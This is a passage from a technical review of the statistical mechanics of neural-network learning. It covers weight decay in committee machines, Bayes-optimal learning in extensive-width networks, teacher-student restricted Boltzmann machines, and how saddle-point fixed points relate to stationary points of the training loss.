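Pérez Ortiz and colleagues find that, with weight decay, the noise level determines whether the ReLU transition is continuous. At β = 10 and λ = 0.1 it is continuous, as in the annealed theory. In the limit β → ∞ with λ = 0.01, it becomes discontinuous, and the student jumps from the memorising to the specialised branch. The annealed theory does not capture this change because it cannot represent the memorising branch. Erf units have a discontinuous transition at both noise levels, jumping from the unspecialised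 branch at β = 10 and from the memorising branch for β → ∞.

This differs from the continuous onset that Afanah and Rosenow find for ReLU units at every β because the two calculations describe different students. With fixed lengths, lowering the noise leaves a distribution over all students that fit the data. With a fixed λ, lowering the noise also sends βλ to infinity, and the distribution contracts around the weights that minimise loss plus penalty. Such a student no longer samples from the correct posterior, so q need not equal R, and a state with q_d > 0 and m_d = 0 can dominate. The order of the transition therefore depends on the training procedure as well as the activation function.

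The learning curve also depends on the task. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues also consider classification, where both networks output only the sign of the summed activations. The student minimises the hinge loss, which penalises examples that the student classifies wrongly or by too small a margin. With βλ = 1 and β → ∞, the specialised branch is the equilibrium state for both ReLU and erf units throughout the plotted range of α. Committees with sign units, by contrast, jump to the specialised branch from the unspecialised one.

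### Why the best weight decay jumps

To see how weight decay and the amount of data interact, Pérez Ortiz and colleagues map the equilibrium state of an erf committee in the plane of α and 1/λ. The student minimises squared loss plus penalty (β → ∞), K is 10, and the teacher's labels contain a little noise, with variance 0.0001. The plane has three regions:

- At small α and strong weight decay, the student is unspecialised.
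- If λ falls below a threshold λ_m, the student memorises at intermediate α.
- With enough data and weak enough weight decay, it specialises. The specialised solution first appears as a metastable state and becomes the equilibrium only at a larger α.

The unspecialised student in this diagram has a lower error than its counterpart with weight vectors of fixed length. As β goes to infinity, the scatter v between students vanishes. Since q_d is also zero, each weight vector reduces to a short component that all units share. An erf unit is almost linear for small inputs, so the student computes roughly the best linear approximation to the teacher. For large K, its error is ½(1/3 − 1/π), or 0.0075, which comes entirely from the teacher's nonlinear part. A student with full-length vectors has an error of 0.015, because its own units add an equally large nonlinear part unrelated to the teacher's.

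The annealed ReLU theory in Afanah and Rosenow's earlier paper contains the same two contributions. For a student with K hidden units and a teacher with M, their formula gives a plateau at 0.045(1 + M/K). The M/K term is the student's contribution, which averages out as K grows. The transition stays close to α̂ = 2π for every ratio M/K they tried, as long as the teacher has far fewer hidden units than inputs.

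With little data, strong weight decay is the right choice because it suppresses the nonlinear part that the student cannot yet learn and prevents memorising, which would increase the error. At small α, a student with strong weight decay matches the Bayes-optimal error. The same penalty becomes harmful once there is enough data to identify individual teacher units, because a specialised student needs weight vectors about as long as the teacher's.

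Two separate ranges of λ then give a low error, one in the unspecialised region and one in the specialised region. Between them, the student may memorise. As α grows, the error in the specialised range drops below the error in the unspecialised one, and the best λ jumps from the first range to the second, just as R jumps in a first-order transition. After the jump, Pérez Ortiz and colleagues find the best λ close to the boundary where memorising stops being the equilibrium state. It has to be small enough to let the student align with the teacher but large enough to discourage memorising.

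In linear regression, if the teacher is a single linear unit with weights of variance one, the best weight decay is the same for every amount of data, because the penalised solution with λ equal to the variance of the label noise is the exact posterior mean. In the committee, by contrast, no single λ attains the Bayes-optimal error at all α, and a λ tuned on a small data set can prevent specialisation on a larger one.

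### The gap to the Bayes-optimal error

Without label noise, the Bayes-optimal error is zero from α = 1 onwards for both erf and ReLU units. Below α = 1, we can calculate it from the fixed-length equations at β = ∞. The best prediction is the average output of all students that fit the data. Because q = R, the error of this average equals the spread of the students' outputs around it, so the average has half the error of a single sampled student. For erf units, the Bayes-optimal error is 0.0075 up to α = 1. For ReLU units, it is 0.045 up to α = 0.57, then declines to 0.016 before dropping to zero at α = 1.

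A student that minimises a penalised loss can come close to this curve if λ is adjusted to its best value as α grows. With a fixed λ, it departs from the curve on one side of the transition or the other. Even the best λ guarantees a low error only in equilibrium, because the memorising branch can remain metastable where the specialised branch is optimal. According to Pérez Ortiz and colleagues, gradient descent can easily get trapped in this metastable state, which more data does not immediately remove.

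## What changes when the hidden layer is as wide as the input?

The theory so far assumes that K is much smaller than N. When K grows in proportion to N, the student has of order N² weights, and the number of examples P must grow as N² for α = P/(NK) to stay finite. Cui, Krzakala and Zdeborová (2023), in *Bayes-optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width*, found that kernel methods, which fit a weighted sum of fixed functions of the input, are optimal when P grows only as N. Networks outperform kernel methods once P reaches order N².

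The results below are for the Bayes-optimal student, which predicts the average output of all students drawn from the exact posterior. Errors are mean squared errors, without the factor ½ that appears in ε_g.

### Why a few overlaps no longer suffice

The Laplace method requires an exponent that is large compared with the number of integration variables. The exponent grows as NK, and there are K² overlaps between two students. When K is proportional to N, both numbers are of order N², so the requirement is not met.

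In a narrow network we could replace all the off-diagonal overlaps by one typical value. To see why this fails here, take the average product of two students' outputs, (1/K) Σ_ij k(ρ_ij), where ρ_ij is the overlap of unit i in one student with unit j in the other, and k(ρ) = Σ c_n ρⁿ is the power series from the Hermite expansion of the activation function. Two unrelated weight vectors have an overlap of order 1/√N, with random sign. The K² pairs contribute as follows:

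- The student learns the linear term early, as in a narrow network, from far fewer than N² examples.
- The quadratic term contributes about (1/K) · K² · c₂/N = c₂K/N, which stays finite.
- The cubic term is at most of order K/N^(3/2), which vanishes, and higher terms are smaller still.

Each off-diagonal overlap is tiny, but together they affect the result through the sum of their squares alone. This sum equals N^(−2) Tr(SS′), where S = Σ_j w_j w_jᵀ is an N × N matrix built from one student's weights and S′ is the corresponding matrix for the other student. The calculation therefore requires the volume of weight space at a given value of Tr(SS′). Fixing this trace is a fourth-order condition on the weights, whereas fixing an ordinary overlap is a second-order condition and leads to a simple determinant.

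### Quadratic units

*Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples* (Maillard, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) solved the case g(x) = x² with equal output weights. The output is then a multiple of xᵀSx, so the student has to estimate the symmetric matrix S from P weighted sums of its entries.

Gaussian weight vectors have no preferred direction, so the eigenvectors of S are randomly oriented. Averaging over their orientation leads to an integral over all rotations O,

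∫ dO exp[(N/2) Tr(O A Oᵀ B)],

known as the spherical or Harish-Chandra–Itzykson–Zuber integral. Its logarithm grows as N² and depends only on the eigenvalues of A and B. In general this limit is very hard to evaluate, but here it reduces to a problem that random-matrix theory has solved, that of recovering a matrix S from a noisy copy

Y = √x S/K + ξ,

where ξ is a symmetric matrix of Gaussian noise with entries of variance 1/N (twice that on the diagonal). The signal-to-noise ratio x takes the place of the variables in the earlier saddle-point equations. If ρ_Y is the density of eigenvalues of Y, noise-free labels give

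(4π²/3) ∫ ρ_Y(y)³ dy = 1 − 2P/N², ε = 2PK/(N³x).

The first equation determines x, and the second gives the error, scaled to be 1 without data and 0 when the student recovers S exactly.

For K ≤ N, the error falls smoothly and reaches zero at α = 1 − K/(2N), which is 0.75 for K = N/2. The student needs fewer examples than it has weights because the rotational symmetry of quadratic units removes about K²/2 of the NK unknowns. For K ≥ N, the threshold is P = N²/2, the number of independent entries in a symmetric matrix.

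Maillard and colleagues' practical algorithm reached this optimal error in every case they examined. It combines message passing with a step that keeps the eigenvectors of a noisy estimate of S and shrinks its eigenvalues. With a single quadratic unit, by contrast, one example per weight is enough in principle, but message passing needs 1.13 per weight.

Gradient descent also did surprisingly well for K = N/2 and noise-free labels. Individual runs from random starting weights had almost exactly twice the optimal error, and averaging the outputs of 64 runs brought the error very close to the optimum. A student sampled from the posterior also has twice the optimal error, so Maillard and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent samples the posterior in this problem, even though its loss is not convex. Gradient descent no longer matched posterior sampling when the labels were noisy. At the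 noise level they tested, every run converged to the same function once α exceeded about 0.6, so averaging no longer helped.

### General activation functions

Rotational symmetry makes the quadratic network solvable but also prevents its hidden units from specialising. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, treat general activation functions, where specialisation is possible. They also let the output weights v_i differ between units. With Σ_i v_i² = 1, the error for one hidden layer is

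ε = c₂(1 − r) + Σ_{n≥3} c_n Σ_i v_i²(1 − q_iⁿ).

Here r measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the student has learned the quadratic part of the teacher's output, and q_i is the student's overlap with the teacher's ith unit. In the theory, q_i depends only on the size of the output weight v_i, so the overlaps can be written as a function of that weight rather than as a K × K matrix.

The free entropy has a term for the labels, a term for the volume of weight space at given q_i, and a matrix term for r. The matrix term is the difficult one because S no longer has a simple distribution once some units have aligned with the teacher. Barbier and colleagues replace the distribution of S with a tractable one that has the same average of Tr(SS′), and evaluate the result with the spherical integral.

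With little data, all q_i are zero and the student learns the best quadratic approximation to the teacher. The higher Hermite components have far more than N² coefficients, so they act as noise. In this "universal" phase, the error is the same whether the teacher weights are Gaussian or ±1. The student can improve on the quadratic approximation only by finding the individual weight vectors, which determine all the components at once. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues had already found in *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (2025) that this specialisation sets in discontinuously.

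Units with large output weights specialise first because they affect the labels more strongly. In an example with four values of v_i, K = N/2 and g(x) = tanh(2x), the units with the largest output weights produce most of the improvement in the error. The next group specialises at α ≈ 10 and changes the error only slightly.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method for sampling the posterior, followed the predicted specialised branch when it started at the teacher's weights. When it started from random weights, it quickly reached the error of the universal phase and stayed there. When the output weights took only a few discrete values, the time it took to leave this phase grew exponentially with N. For Gaussian output weights, the tests were inconclusive about whether specialisation is hard.

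Barbier and colleagues conjecture that their one-layer theory is exact when c₂ = 0, where the matrix term drops out, but they are less sure about the other cases. For g(x) = x² and K below about N, their numerical solution wrongly favours a specialised state. The free entropy there is off by at most about one per cent, and they cannot tell whether the error comes from the approximation or from the numerical evaluation of the integrals.

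### Learning one unit at a time

Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, restrict themselves to activation functions with c₂ = 0, including all odd ones. This removes the matrix problem and allows arbitrary output weights, ordered so that v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … The labels contain Gaussian noise of variance Δ. The student learns the linear part of the output almost perfectly, so we can drop it from k. The fixed-point equations are then

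q_i = m(λ_i), λ_i = (P/N) v_i²/(Δ + ε),

ε = Σ_i v_i² [k(1) − k(q_i)],

where m(λ) is the value of q that maximises λk(q) + q + ln(1 − q).

Nguyen and Barbier derive them without replicas, by a leave-one-out argument. Single out unit i and write each label as

y = v_i g(B_i·x/√N) + (contribution of the other units) + noise.

The posterior mean of the other units' contribution depends only on the data, so we can subtract it from the label. The remaining fluctuation is a sum of many weakly dependent terms. If we treat it as Gaussian with variance ε, the problem becomes learning a single unit from labels with noise variance Δ + ε. Dividing by v_i gives the ratio λ_i above.

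The single-unit problem splits up in the same way. Each component of the weight vector has only a small effect on a label, so we can linearise g in that component. The data then act like a direct measurement of it with Gaussian noise. Adding up the information from all examples gives a signal-to-noise ratio of λk′(q), and for Gaussian variables this ratio equals q/(1 − q). Hence

q/(1 − q) = λk′(q).

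This is the condition for λk(q) + q + ln(1 − q) to be stationary, and taking the maximum selects among its solutions.

Since the lowest-order term in k(q) is cubic, q = 0 is always a local maximum, and q jumps to a positive value when λ crosses a threshold λ_c. For example, g = He₃/√6 gives k(q) = q³ and λ_c ≈ 1.46, and q jumps from 0 to about 0.64 at the threshold. As P grows, the units cross the threshold in order of output weight. Each crossing abruptly lowers the error, which reduces the effective noise Δ + ε for the units that have not yet crossed.

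The equations usually have one solution, but not always. With He₃/√6 units, equal output weights, α = 1.07 and Δ = 0.02, Nguyen and Barbier find three. They propose to choose the one that maximises

F = −(P/N) ln(Δ + ε) + Σ_i [q_i + ln(1 − q_i)],

which they extrapolated from the replica theory, since the leave-one-out argument cannot supply it. In this example F/K is −0.02 at q = 0 and −0.08 at the better of the two specialised solutions, so the student should remain unspecialised.

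### Effective width and power laws

The number of units with q_i > 0 is the effective width K_c. For a unit far above its threshold, 1 − q_i ≈ 1/[λ_i k′(1)], so its contribution to the error is about

v_i² k′(1)(1 − q_i) ≈ v_i²/λ_i = (Δ + ε)N/P.

The output weight cancels, so each learned unit contributes an error of order N/P. An unlearned unit contributes an error of order v_i², and the total error is therefore of order K_cN/P plus the sum of v_i² over the unlearned units.

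Now suppose that the output weights follow a power law, v_i ∝ i^(−b) with b > ½. (Nguyen and Barbier call this exponent β, but it is not an inverse temperature.) Unit i is learnable if (P/N)i^(−2b) exceeds a constant, so

K_c ∝ (P/N)^(1/(2b)).

The unlearned units contribute Σ_{i>K_c} i^(−2b) ∝ K_c^(1−2b), which has the same power of P as K_cN/P. The learning curve thus has two parts:

- While P is much smaller than K^(2b)N, new units keep becoming learnable and ε ∝ P^(1/(2b) − 1).
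- Once P is much larger than K^(2b)N, the student has found all K units and only refines them, so ε ∝ 1/P.

For b = 1, the error first falls as 1/√P, then as 1/P once α reaches order K. According to Nguyen and Barbier, earlier work on networks with few hidden units found the same exponents for activation functions with c₂ ≠ 0, which suggests that the exponents do not depend on the width regime.

When P is proportional to N², the distribution of output weights decides how much of the teacher is learnable:

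| Output weights | Effective width K_c | Bayes-optimal error |
|---|---|---|
| all comparable, or b < ½ | N | constant |
| b = ½ | N/ln N | (ln ln N)/ln N |
| b > ½ | N^(1/(2b)) | N^(1/(2b) − 1) |
| exponentially decaying | ln N | (ln N)/N |
| only a few nonzero | constant | 1/N |

Nguyen and Barbier tested the power laws on students trained with Adam, a variant of gradient descent. The teacher had N = 200, K = 100, tanh(2x) units and b = 1. With α = 2, a student with fewer hidden units than the teacher generalised better than one of full width, because the wider student's extra units could not learn the teacher's and fitted noise instead. Below the best width, the error should fall with the student's width K_s as K_s^(1−2b), the total weight of the teacher units that the student is too narrow to represent, and it roughly did. Students of width K_c also approximately followed both predicted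 powers of P. At large P their error fell more slowly than 1/P, since they did not learn about 5 per cent of the teacher's units, those with the smallest output weights. The experiments do not show whether a real computational barrier or the training settings caused this.

Monte Carlo sampling at N = 200 closely reproduced the predicted overlaps and errors. Those runs started with the first K_c units equal to the teacher's, so they tested the values of q_i but not K_c. Nguyen and Barbier assume the power law for the output weights and motivate it with the statistics of images and word frequencies, which do not directly measure the importance of hidden units.

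A second hidden layer removes the dependence on b. If the layers have K₁ and K₂ units, both proportional to N, the student learns nothing nonlinear until P is of order K₁N. The whole first layer and the strongest units of the second then become learnable together, because neither layer is useful without the other. Beyond that point, the error falls as K₁N/P for any output weights, because the amount of data needed to learn the first layer dominates.

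### When the narrow and wide theories agree

For equal output weights, v_i² = 1/K, the stationarity condition of Nguyen and Barbier becomes

q/(1 − q) = αk′(q)/[Δ + k(1) − k(q)].

With erf units, this is exactly the saddle-point equation of the large but narrow soft committee when R = q and β = 1/Δ. The function k′ equals h/π, and k(1) − k(q) is the spread V between students' outputs. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues find this agreement at every α for activation functions without a second Hermite component, so for these functions it does not matter whether K grows together with N or only afterwards.

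If c₂ is not zero, the off-diagonal overlaps add a term of order c₂K/N, which the narrow theory lacks. The two theories then agree at all α only as K/N goes to zero. Quadratic units show this most clearly. Inserting k(q) = q² and Δ = 0 into the narrow equation gives q = 2α − 1, so the error is

ε = 1 − q² = 4α(1 − α)

for α between ½ and 1, and stays at 1 below α = ½. Maillard and colleagues obtain the same curve from their random-matrix equations in the limit K/N → 0. At K = N/2, however, the true error has already reached zero at α = 0.75, where the narrow formula still gives 0.75.

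For activation functions that allow specialisation, the theories also agree at large α. The aligned weight vectors then determine S, so the off-diagonal overlaps add no information. Each of the NK weights adds Δ/P to the error, which gives ε ≈ Δ/α in both regimes.

The largest difference is at small α. Linear regression on the products of pairs of input components treats the N²/2 entries of S as separate unknowns. From noise-free labels, it learns a fraction 2P/N² = 2αK/N of the quadratic part. At α = 0.2, this is 20 per cent for K = N/2 but only 0.4 per cent for K = N/100. A wide network with ReLU units can therefore improve gradually from the start, much as a kernel method does, while a narrow one stays on its plateau until its units begin to specialise. Odd activation functions have no quadratic part, so wide and narrow networks both have a plateau.

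Even before specialisation, the optimal student can outperform a kernel method. For quadratic units with K much larger than N, its error is 1 − 2P/N², the same as for regression. When K is smaller, it can also exploit the known distribution of the eigenvalues of S. For K = N/2, it recovers S from 0.375N² examples, whereas regression needs 0.5N². The gap widens after specialisation because a method with fixed features cannot align them with the teacher's units. In experiments by Barbier and colleagues with N = 150 and K = 75, a model with fixed random features had a higher error than the optimally trained network, despite having about three times as many parameters.

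## What do the equations predict for networks that learn without labels?

A network can also learn from unlabelled data, by fitting a probability distribution to them. One of the simplest networks of this kind is the restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM). It has N visible units x_i, which hold the data, and K hidden units h_j, which never appear in the data. In the version treated here, all units take the values +1 and −1. Each hidden unit has a link to every visible unit, and the weights on these links form a vector w_j, called the unit's pattern. A configuration of the machine has the energy

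E(x, h) = −(1/√N) Σ_j h_j (w_j·x)

and the probability exp[−βE(x, h)]/Z(W), where Z(W) normalises the distribution.

"Restricted" means that there are no links within a layer. Given x, the hidden units are therefore independent of one another, and summing over their values is easy. The probability of the visible units alone is

p(x | W) ∝ Π_j cosh(β w_j·x/√N).

The machine thus favours data that resemble one of its patterns or the negative of one. The larger β is, the stronger this preference. (The associative memory in the next section is an RBM with other kinds of units.)

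### A teacher without labels

In the teacher–student version, the teacher is an RBM with fixed patterns B_j, K* hidden units and inverse temperature β*. It generates P samples, of which the student sees only the visible units. The student is an RBM with K hidden units and inverse temperature β, and it draws its weights from the posterior distribution

p(W | data) ∝ p₀(W) Π_μ p(x_μ | W),

where p₀ is the prior. This is again a Gibbs distribution, with the negative log-likelihood of the samples as the training loss. But β now has a different meaning. It is the strength of the links in the student's own model of the data, not the weight that the Gibbs distribution gives to the loss.

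Without labels there is no generalisation error in the earlier sense, so we measure success by the overlap R between a teacher pattern and the student pattern that matches it. If the weights are binary, a fraction (1 + R)/2 of them agree with the teacher's. Flipping the signs of a pattern and its hidden unit leaves the machine unchanged, so we can take R to be positive.

Thériault, Tosello and Tantari (2024), in *Modeling Structured Data Learning with Restricted Boltzmann Machines in the Teacher-Student Setting*, derived the saddle-point equations for any fixed K and K*. The work is also a chapter of Thériault's thesis. They use the replica-symmetric ansatz and keep the conjugate variables R̂ and q̂ that come from the Fourier form of the delta functions. For uncorrelated binary patterns that the student learns one to one, the equations are

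R = ⟨tanh(R̂ + √q̂ z)⟩,

q = ⟨tanh²(R̂ + √q̂ z)⟩,

R̂ = β*β (P/N) ⟨tanh(β*βR + β√q z)⟩,

q̂ = β² (P/N) ⟨tanh²(β*βR + β√q z)⟩,

where the angle brackets denote an average over a standard Gaussian variable z, and q is the between-student overlap, as before. The printed version of the last equation has β² in place of β*β inside the tanh, which makes no difference if β = β*.

The first two equations describe a single weight. The data push it towards the teacher's value with strength R̂ and in a random direction with strength √q̂. The tanh is the average of a ±1 variable under this push. The last two equations describe a single hidden unit on a single sample. The student uses what it has learned about the pattern to infer the hidden unit's value, with signal β*βR and noise β√q z. A better estimate of the pattern therefore gives better guesses about the hidden units, and over P samples these guesses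 improve the estimate.

### The amount of data at which learning starts

R = q = 0 always solves the equations. To see when this solution becomes unstable, replace tanh(y) by y for small y. The first equation becomes R = R̂ and the third R̂ = (β*β)²(P/N)R, so a small overlap grows under iteration if

P/N > 1/(β*β)².

For β = β* = 1.2 the threshold is 0.48. In this matched case q = R and q̂ = R̂, and we can choose R̂, compute R and read off P/N:

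| P/N | R | Weights that agree with the teacher's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.99 | 0.35 | 68% |
| 1.45 | 0.55 | 77% |
| 2.39 | 0.77 | 88% |
| 3.34 | 0.88 | 94% |

The overlap grows continuously from zero. For a single hidden unit with binary weights, Huang (2016) also found a continuous onset if the feature is strong enough, followed by a discontinuous transition at a larger data size (*Statistical mechanics of unsupervised feature learning in a restricted Boltzmann machine*).

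Raising β lets the student learn from less data, as the threshold formula predicts, but only up to β = β*. Above β*, the overlap q between students becomes positive at P/N = 1/β⁴, which is below the threshold in the formula. The student then enters a spin-glass phase (q > 0 but R = 0), the counterpart of the committee machine's memorising branch. For β* = 1.2 and β = 2, this phase starts at P/N = 0.06, and the equations give R = 0 until about 0.58. A student with β = 1.2 would start to learn at 0.48. Thériault and colleagues caution that replica symmetry probably fails in this regime, so 0.58 is approximate.

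The threshold in the matched case has independent support from *Learning with Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (Xu, Krzakala and Zdeborová, 2025), a study of students that maximise the likelihood, which is the usual way to train RBMs. The data consist of Gaussian noise plus a few hidden directions, which is equivalent to a teacher RBM with Gaussian visible units and nearly orthogonal patterns. Xu and colleagues proved that the student starts to recover these directions at the same point as the best efficient methods, P/N = 1/β*⁴, where the leading eigenvector of the data's covariance matrix also first correlates with a hidden direction. Learning therefore starts at the same threshold under posterior sampling and likelihood maximisation, but the overlaps beyond it may differ, since they note that the two approaches lead to qualitatively different predictions.

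### Why the number of hidden units does not matter

For uncorrelated patterns, the equations do not contain K or K*, so learning ten patterns from a teacher with ten hidden units takes as many samples as learning one pattern from a teacher with one hidden unit.

The case K = 2 shows why. Hou, Wong and Huang (2019), in *Minimal model of permutation symmetry in unsupervised learning*, write the posterior for binary weights as

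p(W | data) ∝ Π_μ cosh(β w_1·x_μ/√N) cosh(β w_2·x_μ/√N)/cosh(β²Q_12).

The student's two patterns interact only through their overlap Q_12 in the denominator, which comes from Z(W). The denominator keeps both patterns from matching the same teacher pattern. But its slope is zero at Q_12 = 0, so it exerts no force on the student's patterns once they have matched two uncorrelated teacher patterns. The problem then splits into two separate problems with one hidden unit each.

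In committee machines, by contrast, the hidden units specialise only when P grows as NK, because each label is a single number to which all the units contribute. An unlabelled sample contains N numbers, so a number of samples proportional to N is enough for any fixed K. For learning without labels, the threshold in examples per weight is α = 1/[K(β*β)²], which falls as K grows.

According to Thériault and colleagues, the conjecture that K does not matter came from numerical observations in *Phase transitions in Restricted Boltzmann Machines with generic priors* (Barra, Genovese and colleagues, 2016). Hou and colleagues gave a semi-rigorous argument for the critical amount of data, and Thériault and colleagues extended the result to the overlaps and to any fixed K and K*. Thériault and colleagues expect the replica-symmetric solution to be exact when the student has the same prior, β and number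 of hidden units as the teacher.

Thériault and colleagues checked the prediction with Monte Carlo simulations at N = 512. For two student and two teacher units at β = 1.2, the simulated overlaps agreed with the equations, although a small external field steered the student towards the one-to-one solution. They also agreed well for two student units and one teacher unit. In that setup, at β = 2.8, students found the one-to-one solution from random starting weights without an external field. These tests cover very small machines, and the theory assumes that K stays fixed as N grows. RBMs for real data typically have many hidden units, and Thériault and colleagues leave the case of K proportional to N open.

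### Surplus hidden units and lottery tickets

If the student has more hidden units than the teacher, K* of them learn the teacher's patterns as well as they would without the others. The extra units obey the same equations with R = R̂ = 0. They can settle on definite weights, but these weights have no overlap with the teacher's.

The equations have other solutions in which two student units share a teacher pattern, each with a smaller overlap. Their free entropy is lower, so they are metastable. The difference in free entropy shrinks towards the onset of learning, and simulated students near that point jumped back and forth between the solutions. With real-valued weights, some students also got stuck near a solution with a shared pattern when the learning rate fell too quickly.

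Thériault and colleagues propose the oversized student as a toy model of the lottery ticket hypothesis, which says that a large network with random initial weights contains small subnetworks that, when trained alone, can reach about the same accuracy as the whole network. Researchers call these subnetworks winning tickets and think their initial weights happen to make training easy.

To look for winning tickets, they trained a student with eight hidden units on data from a teacher with four, using real-valued weights, N = 512 and β = 4. They kept the four units with the longest weight vectors, reset them to their starting values and trained them again as a separate student. A control student with four units started from random weights. The pruned student learned faster at first, but the control eventually caught up. Its final overlaps also matched the equations, apart from a small shift at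 low P/N, so the numerical check now extends to four hidden units.

The equations explain why length is a good criterion for pruning. For a Gaussian prior with variance one and β = β*, the mean squared weight of a matched unit is 1, while that of a surplus unit is

(1 + 2q̂)/(1 + q̂)².

At β = 4 and P/N = 0.5, this is about 0.34. The data contain no structure for the surplus unit to represent, so the likelihood is higher for weaker links.

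The toy model explains why a smaller network is sufficient, but not why particular starting weights give a head start, because the equations describe only the equilibrium after training. The units that learned fastest had only small overlaps with the teacher at the start, so their advantage did not come from beginning close to the solution. Thériault and colleagues suggest that the shape of the loss around the starting point matters more. Their procedure also differs from the usual experiments in removing whole hidden units rather than individual weights.

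### Correlated patterns are learned in stages

Now suppose that every pair of teacher patterns has the same correlation c. The patterns then have a component in common, which stands out more clearly in the data. Correlated patterns also make the teacher's hidden units tend to take the same value, with some correlation d. Both effects lower the threshold, which becomes

P/N = 1/[(β*β)² λ],  λ = [1 + (K* − 1)c][1 + (K* − 1)d].

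For two hidden units, d = tanh(β*²c). At β = β* = 1 and c = 0.3, the threshold falls from 1 to 0.60 for two teacher units and to 0.36 for three. The threshold still does not depend on the number of student units. When the correlations vary randomly between pairs, the average threshold falls much more slowly as c increases.

What the student learns at this threshold is only the common component. Hou and colleagues found three stages for two hidden units:

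- At first, both student patterns are the same and overlap equally with the two teacher patterns.
- With more data, the student patterns separate from each other, but each still overlaps equally with both teacher patterns.
- Finally, each student pattern aligns with a different teacher pattern.

Each stage begins with a continuous transition. The middle stage has no counterpart in the symmetric solutions for committee machines described earlier. In this stage, the difference between the two student patterns has zero overlap with either teacher pattern, so the student's units are distinct but have not yet specialized to different teacher units. Only q distinguishes this stage, because its diagonal and off-diagonal entries differ while those of R are still equal.

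Correlation makes the last stage harder to reach. If we repeat the stability calculation for differences between teacher patterns, (1 − c)(1 − d) replaces λ. This factor falls as c grows, so the differences are harder to detect. (It only roughly indicates the later thresholds, because the student has learned the common component by then.) Hou and colleagues therefore suggested that a weak but nonzero correlation is best when data are limited.

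Thériault and colleagues found the same three stages in the equations for larger machines, but their simulations, again at N = 512, only partly support the predictions. For two student and two teacher units with β = 1 and c = 0.3, the simulated thresholds and overlaps agreed well with the equations. With a third student unit and the same teacher, the equations predict that the student patterns separate earlier, but the simulated overlaps differed from the predicted ones everywhere above the onset of learning.

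With three student and three teacher units, the simulations disagreed with the equations at strong correlation. The equations predict that the overlap can drop considerably as the correlation c increases, because the last stage moves to larger P/N, but the simulated students showed no significant drop. This weakens the case for a small optimal correlation beyond two hidden units. In all these runs, the patterns are independent under the student's prior but correlated in the teacher, so replica symmetry is not guaranteed. This mismatch alone does not explain the discrepancy, because it is also present with two units, where the simulations still agree with the equations.

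## How do the fixed points relate to stationary points of the training loss?

A fixed point of the saddle-point equations describes a population of students, while a stationary point is a single set of weights at which the gradient of a loss vanishes. Because the free entropy also measures how many students share the same overlaps, a fixed point need not correspond to any stationary point. The two coincide when there is so much data that this count becomes negligible. When the training noise vanishes, they agree only partly, because the equations then describe the best students and ignore most other stationary points. For one model, a dense associative memory, both kinds of point satisfy the same equations.

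### Very noisy training

In the limit of very noisy training, the student minimises f = α̂Kε_g − s over the overlaps. Setting the derivatives of f to zero gives

∂ε_g/∂R_ij = (1/α̂K) ∂s/∂R_ij,

and the same for Q_ij. As α̂ grows, the right-hand side normally shrinks, and the fixed points approach overlaps at which ε_g itself is stationary. By the chain rule, the gradient of ε_g with respect to the weights then vanishes too.

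The exception is the edge of the allowed region, where some combination of the student's vectors lies entirely in the space spanned by the teacher's. The entropy s goes to −∞ there, so its derivatives can grow as fast as α̂. A fixed point near the edge converges to a point where ε_g is stationary only along the edge. One example is the unspecialised solution for two erf units, whose limit for unlimited data, R = S = 0.52 and C = 0.07, lies on the edge because C = 4R² − 1. A direct calculation with the weight vectors confirms that this limit is a stationary point of ε_g for vectors of fixed length. It is a saddle because the error falls when the two units turn towards different teacher units.

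With three or more erf units, the poor state with R < S also has a limit of this kind. For K = 3, this limit lies near R = −0.32 and S = 0.67, with an error of 0.007.

A metastable fixed point can also exist where the loss has no local minimum. Biehl and colleagues found that a very large erf committee can stay unspecialised at every α̂. The free-energy barrier that keeps it there comes from the entropy alone, since the generalisation error falls as soon as R becomes positive.

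We can also skip the entropy and look for stationary points of ε_g directly. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, did this for ReLU networks whose weight vectors can have any length. They wrote the conditions for stationarity as equations in Q and R that do not contain N, and found families of poor local minima. In each family, a certain number of student units point away from their teacher units, and the remaining units compensate for the error.

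To see whether training reaches these minima, Huang and colleagues ran gradient descent on ε_g from 10,000 random starting points, with 17 hidden units in both networks. The final errors clustered at separate levels that matched the predicted ones. The usual ansatz excludes these minima because it gives all diagonal overlaps the same value R. For ReLU units, it includes the state in which every unit is reversed, but not those in which only a few are.

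### Typical minimisers at zero temperature

At zero temperature only the weights with the lowest training loss remain in the Gibbs distribution, so the equations describe typical global minimisers. A metastable solution can also describe a local minimum. If the lowest loss attainable at a given R has a local minimum as a function of R, the student with that loss is a local minimum of the training loss. But the equations describe only the students with the lowest loss around each such value of R, and most stationary points can have a higher loss.

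The fixed points can miss most stationary points of the training loss, as the single unit with loss u²/2 from the section on the replica calculation shows. Its total loss is ½wᵀAw, where A = Σ_μ x_μx_μᵀ/N and w has length √N. On the sphere, this function is stationary at every eigenvector of A, which gives 2N stationary points, counting both signs. The zero-temperature equations give only the smallest eigenvalue, (√α − 1)², so they describe just two of these points. At α = 4, the loss is N/2 at the minimum and 9N/2 at the maximum. The other stationary points are saddles with losses between these values.

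### Counting every stationary point

To count the others, researchers use the Kac–Rice formula. For a loss E(w) with gradient ∇E and matrix of second derivatives H, the number of stationary points is

∫ dw δ(∇E(w)) |det H(w)|.

The delta function selects the points where the gradient vanishes. Near such a point the gradient is approximately H times the displacement, so the delta function alone would contribute 1/|det H|. Multiplying by |det H| makes each point count once. Restricting the integral to points where H has no negative eigenvalues counts only the minima. The average count over data sets usually grows or shrinks exponentially in N, and its logarithm divided by N is the complexity.

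The average is hard to compute because the gradient of a training loss is not Gaussian, even when the inputs are. *Local minima of the empirical risk in high dimension* (2025) instead applies the formula to a larger set of Gaussian variables whose zeros, under certain conditions, correspond to the local minima. The method covers models that depend on several weight vectors, but the worked examples are convex. *Exploring high-dimensional random landscapes* (2025) states that, to its authors' knowledge, the count has not yet been done for two-layer networks with nonlinear units.

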